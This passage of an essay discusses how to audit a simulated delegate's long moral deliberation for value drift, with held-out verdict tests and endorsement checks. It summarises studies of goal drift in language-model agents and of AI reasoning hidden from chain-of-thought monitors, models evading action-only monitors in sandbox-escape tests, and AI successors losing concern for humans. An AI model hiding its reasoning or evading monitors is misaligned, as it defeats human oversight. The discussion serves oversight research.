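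A second thought experiment leaves out the bad arguments. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) tells the story of murder-Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for a million dollars. Then somebody offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. With 99% of his pacifism he still wouldn't kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity. He thinks it over and decides that he can safely take five pills.

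The Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original reluctance. He still doesn't want to be a murderer, but he minds a little less, and he is comfortable going down to 90%. If every Gandhi accepts a further loss of five percentage points, no reluctance remains after 20 rounds and 100 pills. None of these Gandhis made a mistake by his own standards. An inspector who asked each one whether he understood the offer and approved of the result would have passed all 100 pills.

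### Adding up small changes

The size of the total depends on whether the changes cancel out. Suppose a delegate thinks for 10,000 years and its values change by 0.01 each year, on a scale where the widow would only just notice a change of 0.1. No yearly inspection finds anything. If the direction of each change is random, most of them cancel. The typical distance after N random changes of size s is

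s × √N = 0.01 × √10,000 = 1,

so the delegate ends up noticeably different but still recognisable. If all the changes point the same way, the distance is

s × N = 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

That is a thousand times the smallest change she could notice. Real changes would probably fall between these extremes. If 55% of them point one way and 45% the other, the surplus of 1,000 changes moves the delegate a distance of about 10.

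In the case of the widow's own fortune, a small drift may be enough to reverse the advice. Her delegate starts out discounting future lives at 1% a year, as she does, and the rate falls by 0.001 percentage points every year. Nobody would object to a move from 0.950% to 0.949%. But giving now and investing are equally good at a rate of about 0.88%, so the advice reverses around year 120, even though the change recorded for that year is no larger than any other.

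An auditor who adds up the changes is more likely to notice a slow movement than one who only looks at each change separately. With the 55 to 45 split, the direction is hard to attribute to chance after 400 years, since random changes would produce such an uneven split only about one time in twenty. By then the delegate has typically moved 0.4, with most of the damage still ahead. But somebody has to measure the changes, and a delegate that doesn't notice a change won't write an entry about it. The widow would do better to ask the delegate the same questions every ten years and plot the answers. Frequent comparisons catch a sudden blunder before it does much harm, but to see a slow movement she has to compare answers given centuries apart.

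A steady change in one direction can come from learning as well as from drift. A person who gradually came to see that slavery was wrong would have produced the same sort of line on the plot. The widow can only infer that something is pushing the delegate that way, and then look for the cause.

Armstrong suggested another way to look for such a push, which is to count the different end points the process can reach. If ten trillion sets of starting values lead to only a thousand outcomes, the process influences the result more than the values people start with. Armstrong took this as a sign of a flawed process. A commenter disagreed, because there may be fewer good end points than starting points. Whoever is right, the widow would want to know if delegates with completely different temperaments all stopped caring about promises by year 600.

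### A rolling auditor and a fixed auditor

The inspector has to judge from some point of view, and there are two obvious choices. A *rolling auditor* judges each stage by the values of the stage before it, so the stage at year 401 has to satisfy the delegate of year 400. A *fixed auditor* compares every stage with the original.

The rolling auditor's standard drifts along with the deliberation it audits. If it tolerates any change smaller than 0.1, it approves all 10,000 changes of 0.01, even when they add up to 100. In the murder-Gandhi story, each buyer audits his own purchase this way. More generally, C may be unacceptable to A even if B is acceptable to A and C is acceptable to B, because A and B use different standards.

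In the plan Bentham's Bulldog calls an escalating ladder, philosophers grade AI systems that are slightly better at philosophy than they are, and those systems grade the next generation, so the auditor changes at each step. He admits that the ability to recognise philosophy better than one's own might run out at some level, but he would find it a bit surprising if it stopped abruptly.

The graders are supposed to reward skill and ignore whether they agree with the conclusions, except when an answer is so wrong that the reasoning must have been terrible. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid copying the philosophers' prejudices, but it removes the only protection the widow might have had. A generation of AI systems that argues brilliantly and cares slightly less about promises gets full marks, then writes the tests for its successors. Even without such a bias, small losses add up. If each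 generation has a 98% chance of preserving what the widow cares about, the chance that 50 generations in a row do so is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Bentham's Bulldog would also run several AI systems at each level and trust them where they agree, but that wouldn't remove a tendency they all share.

*Value drift threat models*, a post about AI systems that build their own successors, argues that after enough generations, the only traits left are those that survived every handover. Curiosity about better tools and a desire for power would tend to survive because they are useful almost everywhere. Concern for humans is not useful in this way, and each successor may have a slightly different idea of what it means. A value with a 99.9% chance of surviving each year has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. The system may notice the drift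 and stop it, but it may also decide that the drift is correct moral reasoning, as people do about the change in attitudes to slavery.

The fixed auditor catches this. Suppose it raises an alarm when the delegate is more than 3 away from the original on the scale used above. A delegate whose changes all point one way reaches that limit after 300 years, while one whose changes are random has about a 0.5% chance of reaching it in 10,000 years. But the alarm is the same whether the delegate has been corrupted or has learned something. A commenter under Armstrong's post considered an AI that refuses any change leading to values its owner now finds objectionable. Such an AI would be safe in a sense, but a committed racist who used it would stay racist forever. Another commenter compared the fear of Armstrong 7 to the reaction of children who learn that adults care more about work than play and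 set out to solve the "problem of growing up".

The same commenter who discussed the racist proposed a compromise between the two: limit the number of steps between a person and their extrapolated self to two or three, a limit that could be raised later if the extrapolated self approves. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* also offers a compromise by giving Gandhi a *fence*, a limit fixed in advance. He swears to take only five pills, or hands his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The number five is arbitrary, but the limit helps because he chose it while he was still fully pacifist, and the friend enforces it against a later Gandhi who would like to raise it to ten.

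The widow is in a better position than Gandhi, since her delegate can't leave the simulation or bribe her executor. She could instruct the executor to pause the delegate whenever its discount rate leaves the range from 0.9% to 1.1%, and to have a fresh copy of her read the entries that led there. The copy would still have to decide whether to let the delegate continue, but this ensures that someone with the widow's values reviews all the steps, not just the latest one, before the advice reverses. This limit is easy to set because the discount rate is a number and she knows roughly what rate would change the decision. It would be much harder for her to say how far the delegate's sense of gratitude may change.

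### Changes that are not arguments

So far, the record has been accurate, but it could also be wrong about why the delegate changed its mind. Suppose the entry for year 400 reads, "I went back to the argument about time and space, and now find it completely convincing." The inspector checks the argument, finds it respectable and passes the stage. But the delegate had read the same argument in years 40, 150 and 290 without being convinced. By year 400 it had gone a century without company, and living people had come to seem unreal to it. Loneliness changed its mind, but the delegate doesn't know this, so it isn't lying. Boredom could have the same effect by making a simple view attractive just because it would end the work, and so could a slight, lasting change in mood.

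Because the delegate is simulated, the widow can test the explanation. She restores its state from the start of year 400 and reruns the year 20 times with the argument and 20 times without it. If the delegate changes its mind in 18 of the first 20 runs and in 17 of the others, the argument made little difference. She can then go back to year 300 and rerun the century, this time giving the delegate company. These reruns take a lot of computing, so she would save them for changes that affect the advice. They also work best when one cause acts at one time. Rerunning a single stage can't remove a temperament that has soured over 400 years for many small reasons.

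True facts can also mislead an inspector. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that nobody can hold all the world's knowledge in mind, so someone has to choose what an extrapolated person learns. That person might care more about other people after reading a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after a hundred stories of people treating each other badly. Every story could be true, and every entry in the record could pass inspection. The inspector would also need to ask who chose the reading and what the delegate would have thought after reading something else.

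Keeping a record can itself bias the delegate against values it can't justify. *Value drift threat models* observes that people care about many things, such as fun, that tend to disappear when they write moral philosophy and have to justify every thought to others. The widow feels that the nurse who looked after her husband should have something, but she has no argument for this that would withstand philosophical scrutiny. An inspector who demands a reason for every judgement will accept an entry in which the delegate argues against giving the nurse anything, and question one in which it simply remains grateful. Over a thousand years, that inspector could help remove whatever the widow values but can't defend. She should therefore let the delegate keep a judgement without giving a reason, and ask for reasons only when it wants to drop a judgement.

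*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on how agents lose sight of a goal without anyone arguing them out of it. The researchers put four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. In one experiment, the model's overall goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, but it first had to maximise profit for between 2 and 64 trading quarters, after which it was supposed to return to the original goal. The researchers ran each version with 20 random seeds and scored drift from 0 to 1 against a run that had pursued low emissions from the beginning. A model that put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies in the comparison run and 60% after the profit-maximising period would score 0.2.

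The models tended to drift more the longer they had pursued profit. The strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never drifted in what it bought across 240 simulations. But in the hardest version, with 64 quarters of profit-seeking and emails urging it to continue, it scored 0.72 for failing to sell the polluting companies it already owned. The other models also drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly. A record of the delegate's decisions would miss most of this drift. If the widow's delegate stops asking itself about the nurse, there is no decision to record. The inspector therefore needs a list of the widow's concerns and the date the delegate last considered each one.

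Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated word, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When they filled that phase with examples of the model responding in gibberish, the models were increasingly likely to keep responding in gibberish. The researchers treat this as suggestive evidence that the models were imitating their own past behaviour. A delegate that rereads its diary every morning might likewise continue old habits because the diary records them.

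These models at least reported their drift fairly well. When the researchers asked them at the end what goal they were following, the ones that had drifted more named a changed goal more often. Stronger wording in the instructions greatly reduced drift when the only pressure came from emails and news articles. But these results concern drift from an assigned goal over at most a few hundred pages of text, so they provide little evidence about how a person's deepest concerns would change over centuries.

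### Whether the record matches the thinking

A delegate could write an excellent record and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found this in their VALDI study. They collected 4,941 situations in which somebody asks for advice. For each, a model first stated which of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement, the advice should encourage or discourage. It then gave the advice, either at once or after reasoning in four written steps. An AI judge identified the values in the advice and scored how well they matched the stated ones. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.3.

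GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered immediately and 0.422 when it reasoned first. On a sample of 500 situations, reasoning also lowered the scores of two small open models, but it slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's score. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

The researchers next added AI auditors, which compared the text with the stated values and had it rewritten where the two differed. Some auditors corrected the reasoning, some the final advice and some both. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on 500 situations after up to two rounds of correction. In a separate test on 60 situations, people chose between the corrected and uncorrected advice without knowing which was which.

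| What the auditors corrected | Agreement with stated values | How often people preferred the corrected advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, advice given at once | 0.451 | – |
| Nothing, advice after reasoning | 0.432 | – |
| The reasoning | 0.444 | 60% |
| The advice | 0.577 | 65% |
| Both | 0.521 | 71% |

Correcting the reasoning hardly raised the judge's score, but the comparison favours the auditors of the advice. Those auditors used the same AI judge that later produced the scores, and kept a rewrite only if that judge rated it at least as highly as the best version so far. The human raters, who had no part in the corrections, were most positive about auditing both the reasoning and the advice. In VALDI, the auditors also had a list of the right values to compare the advice with. If the widow had such a list for future people, she wouldn't need to audit the delegate's steps at all. She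 can learn from the study that the move from the last entry to the final advice is also a step, and that she should inspect it as carefully as the others.

It is worse for her if the important thinking never appears in the record. Researchers already read the written reasoning of AI systems to find out what the systems are planning. This is the closest thing to a step audit in regular use, but it is becoming less reliable. AISI's report on monitoring found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which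 a model learns from huge amounts of text. So a delegate capable enough to be worth consulting may also be able to do more of its thinking without recording it.

Watching only a system's actions is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded an action-only monitor more often than older ones did. AISI concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. An auditor therefore has reason to keep reading the record, but to treat a clean record as weaker evidence when the delegate is more capable.

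A simulated human brain leaves a more complete record than written reasoning does. The computer can store the state of every neuron at every moment, including any effects of loneliness on the delegate in year 400. But nobody knows how to read a person's values from billions of neurons, so for now the inspector would still depend mainly on what the delegate wrote and on rerunning the stages that look suspicious.

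## Testing conclusions on the original person's verdicts about held-out cases

The widow couldn't hide tests among the value questions, because the only answers she had to those were her own. Those answers may still be useful if the questions are small enough. She doesn't know how much future people matter in general, but she can probably say whether she would rather save 100 people this year or 105 people in ten years. A *held-out case* is a concrete question like this, on which the original person records a verdict that the delegate never sees.

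The test works like this:

1. Somebody other than the delegate writes a few hundred short cases about future people, risk, promises, gratitude and whatever else the widow cares about.
2. The widow gives her verdict on each case, and answers the cases again a few weeks later.
3. The delegate thinks for its thousand years and hands in a written conclusion.
4. Readers who haven't seen her verdicts work out what the conclusion implies in each case.
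5. The widow counts how often the implied verdict is the same as hers.

Take the delegate that decided all her concerns were really about saving as many lives as possible. In one case, she has promised £5,000 to repair a village school, then learns that the money would save a life elsewhere. She would keep the promise, but the delegate's conclusion implies that she should break it. Such a delegate can pass every test of coherence and still fail dozens of these cases, because it can't revise verdicts it hasn't seen. If it had seen her judgement about the school, it could have revised that judgement in reflective equilibrium until everything fitted.

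If the conclusion is a utility function, the readers only have to calculate which option scores higher. A conclusion in words may be too vague to determine which option is better. "Show due concern for future people" settles hardly any cases, so the readers should mark the rest as undecided and report how many there are. Otherwise a vague conclusion could get a high score from the few easy cases it does settle.

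They also need to ask the question in exactly the form the widow answered. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 people and found that the act people judge to be worse can depend on how the researcher asks. If the widow chose between two options, the readers should use the conclusion to choose between the same two rather than rate each separately.

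### What the delegate remembers and can predict

The delegate has all the widow's memories up to the time her brain was copied. If she recorded her verdicts the week before, then on its first day it can write down the ones it remembers and later fit its conclusion to them. She should therefore look at the cases only after the copying, but soon after, because her own values may change too.

The widow would learn little by asking the delegate for its own verdicts, because it knows her extremely well even if it has never seen the cases. On its first day it would answer nearly all of them as she does. Centuries later it might still remember how she used to think, just as the woman who reversed her politics could probably say at fifty-five how she would have voted at twenty-five. If the delegate had drifted and wanted to pass, it could predict the widow's answers and give those. The readers have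 to apply its written conclusion to the cases because that is what her executors, or an AI, will act on.

Tests of language models' moral abilities have a similar problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 such evaluations in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that all but one scored the models' verdicts. Three quarters compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of a crowd. But a model that understands moral concepts doesn't necessarily act on them, so a high score on verdicts is weak evidence of how it will behave.

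A cunning delegate could also build its predictions of the widow's verdicts into its conclusion. It might advise her to follow her usual judgement in everyday matters, but to count all lives equally whenever money can affect people a century from now. If the held-out cases are all about everyday matters, this conclusion will match her verdicts almost perfectly.

### How close a match to expect

The widow won't match even herself perfectly. Suppose she answers 200 cases twice, a month apart, and gives the same verdict in 85% of them. If a faithful delegate's conclusion matches her verdicts at the same rate, its score on 200 cases will vary by chance with a standard error of

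√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. A match of 84% is then no evidence of drift. A match of 75% is four standard errors too low, which would almost never happen by luck. The 85% is itself an estimate from 200 cases, and allowing for this raises the standard error of the difference to about four points. A gap of ten points would still be hard to explain by chance.

A match of 84% doesn't prove that the delegate is faithful either. If drift had reversed its verdict in 3% of the cases, the score would fall by only about two points, and the widow couldn't tell that drop from bad luck.

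The 85% is made up, but researchers have measured how stable people's moral judgements are. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of the two studies, 52 participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and every session included the same six pairs of patients. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 86–88% of the time on the three contested pairs.

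These figures can't directly replace the 85%, because they measure how often people gave the more common of their two answers. If the widow gives her usual answer 86% of the time, her answers in two sessions will match about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), since they match when she gives her usual answer both times or neither time. The table applies this calculation to different sets of cases.

| Cases | How often she gives her usual answer | How often two of her sessions agree |
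|---|---|---|
| All clear | 99% | 98% |
| Half clear, half contested | 92.5% | 87% |
| All contested | 86% | 76% |

A written principle always implies the same answer to a given case, whereas her answers vary. A principle that always implied her usual answer would match a single recording at the rate in the middle column rather than the right-hand column. On the mixed set, a score above 87% is therefore as good as she could manage herself, and 92.5% is about the highest score any conclusion is likely to get. A score slightly below 92.5% could mean slight drift, or that the principle is simpler than the way she judges.

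Other studies have found similar instability. Boerstler and colleagues cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants reversed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others in dilemmas like the runaway trolley. Those who changed their answer once were more likely to change it again a week later, so most of them probably had no lasting reason for the change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). On average, participants changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved difficult trade-offs.

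The widow also needs to know how well a delegate made from a stranger would do. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and used it to predict choices between every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Part of the disagreement came from the fitting, since models fitted to a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only 88.6%. But a gap of six points is only about two standard errors on 200 cases, so with a poor choice of cases the widow could barely tell her own delegate from one made from somebody else.

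She could make the test more sensitive by using more contested cases, because a stranger will agree with her on the clear ones anyway. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the difficult cases, which reveal the most about where a person draws the line, are also the ones people answer least consistently. She can partly correct for this by answering each case five times on different days and recording the majority verdict. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority will match it about 98% of the time. Participants took around ten seconds over a contested pair. At that speed, 1,000 answers would take her less than three hours, though she would probably want to think for longer.

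The original person can use each case only once. If she tells the delegate which cases it failed and asks it to think again, it can adjust its conclusion to fit them. Choosing among many delegates causes a similar problem. Suppose she tests 20, and each one's conclusion would match her verdicts 80% of the time in the long run. If their mismatches fall on different cases, the luckiest will probably score about 85% on a set of 200. She should therefore reserve a second set of cases and retest the winner on it.

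### Simulations of real people

Nobody can copy a brain yet, but researchers have used language models to imitate particular people and tested the imitations on answers withheld from the models. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model read each transcript and answered surveys as that person. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the simulations in the paper's original 2024 version predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

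In a later revision of the paper, Park and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and compared several ways of answering 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| How the answer was produced | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
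| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, where 100% would match the person's own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on this measure without using any information about the individual. The best of these simulations got about two thirds of the way from 75% to 100%.

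Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with other survey questions, since a simulation could have looked those answers up. Even so, participants had directly stated in their interviews the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions.

The extra information didn't help to predict what people did in games with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of simulations built from interviews and surveys differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations given only basic facts about the person. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. The widow's verdicts on imaginary cases have the same weakness,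 because she might say she would keep the promise about the school and then break it when the choice was real.

Other researchers got much worse results with new questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested these "digital twins" in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored how close each twin's answers came to the person's, with 1 for a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model without information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged only 0.20. The twins' answers were close to people's in general, but they poorly predicted how one person's answers would differ from another's.

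*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem on personality questionnaires. Many models had a low average error because they stayed near the scores people usually get, though GPT-4 did better in some cases. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that noise in people's own answers limits how well any twin can match them, and that some well-known test materials may have been in the models' training data.

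A copy of the widow's brain would start out far closer to her than any of these simulations, but the studies show how misleading a match rate alone can be. If her delegate's conclusion scores 84%, she should compare this with how often her own verdicts match when she is retested, and with the score of a conclusion from someone who has never met her.

### Whether a mismatch is drift or growth

Suppose the delegate's conclusion matches the original person's verdicts in only 75% of held-out cases. She can be fairly sure that the conclusion departs from her verdicts, but the delegate may have either lost something she cares about or corrected mistakes in her intuitions.

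Keswani and colleagues had the same difficulty with people who had changed their minds. About half of their participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Perhaps these people got tired and looked only at what mattered most to them. Or perhaps they worked out what mattered most by making the choices, in which case their later answers were better. An AI serving them should ignore the change if it came from tiredness, but follow it if it came from reflection. The researchers concluded that it is rarely possible to tell which from choices alone, and recommended asking people for their reasons too.

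The widow can write down beforehand which influences she distrusts. For example, she may suspect that photographs affect her too much. In one case she chose to save a girl whose name and picture she had seen instead of ten children she knew nothing about, while the delegate's conclusion implies saving the ten. She can then look at a version of the case without the name and picture. If she chooses the ten, the delegate has probably corrected a mistake by her own standards, and the mismatch counts as growth. This test requires extra cases and works only for influences she already suspects. She may also decide, on seeing both versions, that knowing someone's name is a good reason to help them first.

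She can also mark some *core cases*, whose verdicts she is certain she would never give up. For example, she might be certain that a surgeon must not kill a patient to give his organs to five others. If the delegate's conclusion implies that the surgeon should do it, she rejects the conclusion, however well it fits her verdicts on other cases. This protects her against the worst kinds of drift without requiring the delegate to agree with her about everything.

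Core cases also have drawbacks. Firm convictions can be mistaken, as they were in slave-owning societies, so the more core cases the widow marks, the more of today's mistakes she protects. If she marks only a few, nearly all delegates will pass, including one that has stopped discounting future lives. She could also slip when answering. Even if she gives her usual answer 99% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 verdicts will differ from it, so she should answer the core cases several times before using them to reject anything.

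If the original person answered each held-out case five times, she knows which verdicts she always repeated and which varied. A mismatch on a verdict she always repeated is a reason to investigate, and is more worrying than a mismatch on one that varied.

She could ask the delegate for its reason in a few of these cases, without hearing its whole conclusion. If the reason is a fact she didn't know, she can check the fact and answer the case again. If it is an argument, she may not be able to tell whether the delegate has taught her something or merely persuaded her. Once the delegate knows about these cases, she can't use them for another test.

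### When many principles fit the same verdicts

Even if a delegate's conclusion matches all of the widow's verdicts, a different conclusion may match them equally well. Suppose that in all her cases, the widow must choose between saving people now and saving more people at some time in the next 50 years. One delegate concludes that she should discount lives by 1% a year, however far in the future they are. Another concludes that she should discount them by 1% a year for only the first 50 years, so that a life in 300 years counts as much as a life in 50. Both conclusions imply the same verdict in every one of her cases.

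They disagree about her fortune, though. A steady discount of 1% favours giving the money away now. If the discount stops after 50 years, the 4,800 lives that the fund would save on average count as much as about 2,919 lives today (4,800 / 1.01^50). That is more than the 2,000 she could save now, so this favours investing. She could record ten thousand more verdicts about the next 50 years without learning which delegate to follow. Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence doesn't determine which of several theories is right.

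The discount that stops can be a sensible view, though she might dismiss it as contrived. For instance, somebody might care more about people whose lives could overlap with those of children they know, and regard everyone later as equally distant. Preferring simple principles is risky too, because not discounting at all is simpler than either conclusion, and a preference for simplicity led the other delegate to forget about her promise and the nurse.

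Adding cases about people a hundred years from now will catch some drift. But she asked the delegate about these people because she didn't trust her own judgement about them, so her verdicts on these cases are likely to be among her least stable. If she settles what she thinks about the next hundred years, she will face the same difficulty when she asks about the next five hundred.

Armstrong makes a more general argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Imagine that an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. To work out what the person wants, the observer has to split this behaviour into a *reward function* R, which describes the person's goals, and a *planner* p, which describes how the person turns goals into actions, including any mistakes. The two fit the behaviour π if

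p(R) = π.

Many pairs satisfy this equation. The person could be perfectly rational and have a goal R that rewards exactly what they do. They could also have the opposite goal, −R, and be so irrational that they always do the worst thing for it. Or the planner could produce π whatever the goal, in which case R could be anything. More observation can't distinguish between these pairs, because they all predict the same behaviour.

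Armstrong proves that the absurd pairs are either simpler than the sensible one or more complex by only a fixed amount, so choosing the simplest pair won't reliably pick out the sensible one. People infer one another's values all the time, so they must be relying on assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong argues that they can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone.

Armstrong illustrates this with a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider sends a signal, and then presses another. The signal could be like brain surgery that stops the agent from doing what it wants, it could release the agent from a tiresome duty so that it can do what it wants, or it could change what the agent enjoys. A commenter objected that the question doesn't apply to such a simple mechanism, and asked what the values of a retractable pen would be. Armstrong answered that many human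 values behave like this agent, because people are swayed by things that may or may not be relevant to what they value. A century of loneliness could be such a signal for the widow's delegate. Its behaviour changes in the same way whether loneliness damaged its values or freed it from a prejudice.

The widow's position isn't quite as bad as the observer's, because she can say which of her verdicts she regards as mistakes. When she writes that photographs affect her too much, she specifies part of the planner. But these statements are also her judgements, and she could be wrong about them.

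An experiment with language models shows how easily someone can draw the wrong principle from a set of verdicts. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models up to 40 choices by the same user, in which a moral value always went together with a superficial feature. For example, a user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then separated the two and asked the models whether the user would prefer an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

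On average, the models predicted the choice that fitted the moral value only 30% of the time, and none of them reached 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the deeper value helped somewhat, but they still scored below 50%. They made no logical error, because the examples fitted both explanations equally well. But most people would expect a user to care more about harm than about formal language, and the models' predictions usually didn't reflect that.

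The widow can use the same method to improve her cases. If the charity she promised to help is also the cheapest way to save lives in every case, no one can tell from her verdicts whether she cares about the promise or about saving lives cheaply. She should include some cases in which keeping the promise means saving fewer lives, and others in which she has promised nothing to the cheapest charity. She can separate any two features this way if she thinks of them. But a fund that lasts a hundred years may differ from her everyday choices in some respect that never occurred to her, and then none of her cases will test that difference.

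## Asking the original person to endorse the answer

After these tests, the widow could read the delegate's conclusion and decide whether she accepts it. *Endorsement* is the original person's approval of the conclusion after learning what it is. Endorsement leaves the decision to the person whose values the delegate should serve, and she may notice a loss she never thought to test for. For example, if the plan leaves nothing to the nurse, she will probably see that within a minute.

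### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered a check like this for coherent extrapolated volition. Before the AI acted, a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the outcome the AI had worked out. The judge could approve it or stop it, but could not ask for changes. Yudkowsky reasoned that programmers who kept adjusting the outcome until they liked it would be taking over the world, while stopping would leave humanity no worse off than before.

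He also wanted to limit the programmers to three attempts, since choosing one of three outcomes gives them only about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Arbital adds that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Looking at the outcome tempts people to interfere. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks building such an AI. If they look ahead, they find a future without glorious deaths in battle and may override it in horror. If they refuse to look on principle, a fault they could have spotted may turn their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky asked himself what he would advise terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid mistakes. He would not want them to discover that everyone ends up an atheist and then interfere, so he tried to follow the advice he would give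 them.

A judge who can return only one bit has less room to meddle. In one version on Arbital, the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw. The widow can use a less drastic version, in which she reads "invest everything for a hundred years" and tells her executor yes or no.

### Should shock count against the answer?

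Yudkowsky doubted his own proposal, asking "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagined showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but other people would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to accept that black people were people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led to this. A Last Judge from 1800 could easily have returned a 0. Yudkowsky thought that something about the future was certain to horrify people today however well things went, because moral standards would progress beyond theirs.

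Yudkowsky also gave an example that is hard to judge today. In it, people in the future decide that infants have a right to develop in their own way, and take them off the path to becoming ordinary humans. The Last Judge sees the weeping parents, reads the philosophers' wise justifications, and has to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, but he thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some of the answers wrong.

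The widow has to decide how much her own shock should count. Suppose the other checks have left her 70% confident that the delegate's conclusion is good by standards she accepts. If she approves 60% of good conclusions and 50% of bad ones, her approval raises this to

P(good | approval) = (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74.

Her refusal lowers it to about 65%. The table compares this with two other ways of judging, using made-up but plausible rates.

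| How she judges | Good conclusions she approves | Bad conclusions she approves | Confidence after approval | Confidence after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses whatever shocks her | 20% | 5% | 90% | 66% |
| Gives shock some weight | 60% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| Ignores shock and follows the argument | 92% | 90% | 70% | 65% |

In the first row, her approval is strong evidence that a conclusion is good, but she rejects four out of five good conclusions. Those she accepts will mostly be close to what she already thought, so she hardly needed a thousand years of work to reach them. In the last row, she accepts nearly everything, so her answer is almost no evidence of whether a conclusion is good. To be 95% confident in a conclusion she approves, she would have to approve good conclusions about eight times as often as bad ones.

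Approval is even weaker evidence when the delegate can try repeatedly. Suppose it offers a new conclusion after each refusal, and she judges each one separately at the rates in the middle row. She approves one within three attempts 94% of the time if its conclusions are always good, and 88% of the time if they are always bad. Her approval then raises her confidence only from 70% to 71%.

The widow might reasonably apply different standards to warnings and to positive advice. Yudkowsky imagined that people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this was probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they had, but he didn't think it was a good reason to fill their lives with cheesecake. If the delegate begs the widow not to sell a house, she loses little by keeping it without understanding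 why. She should want to understand much more before following advice to leave nothing to people alive now.

### Ways of asking for approval

How much approval is worth also depends on what she learns before she gives it.

| Form of endorsement | What the widow receives | What she returns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare veto | The conclusion | Yes or no | She refuses something good because she doesn't understand it |
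| Approval after explanation | The conclusion and the reasons for it | Yes or no, after asking questions | The delegate talks her into something bad |
| Approval in stages | One small change at a time | Yes or no to each change | Every change passes but the total is unacceptable |
| Reversible trial | The results of following the advice for a while | Continue or reverse | The trial changes her, or does damage she can't undo |

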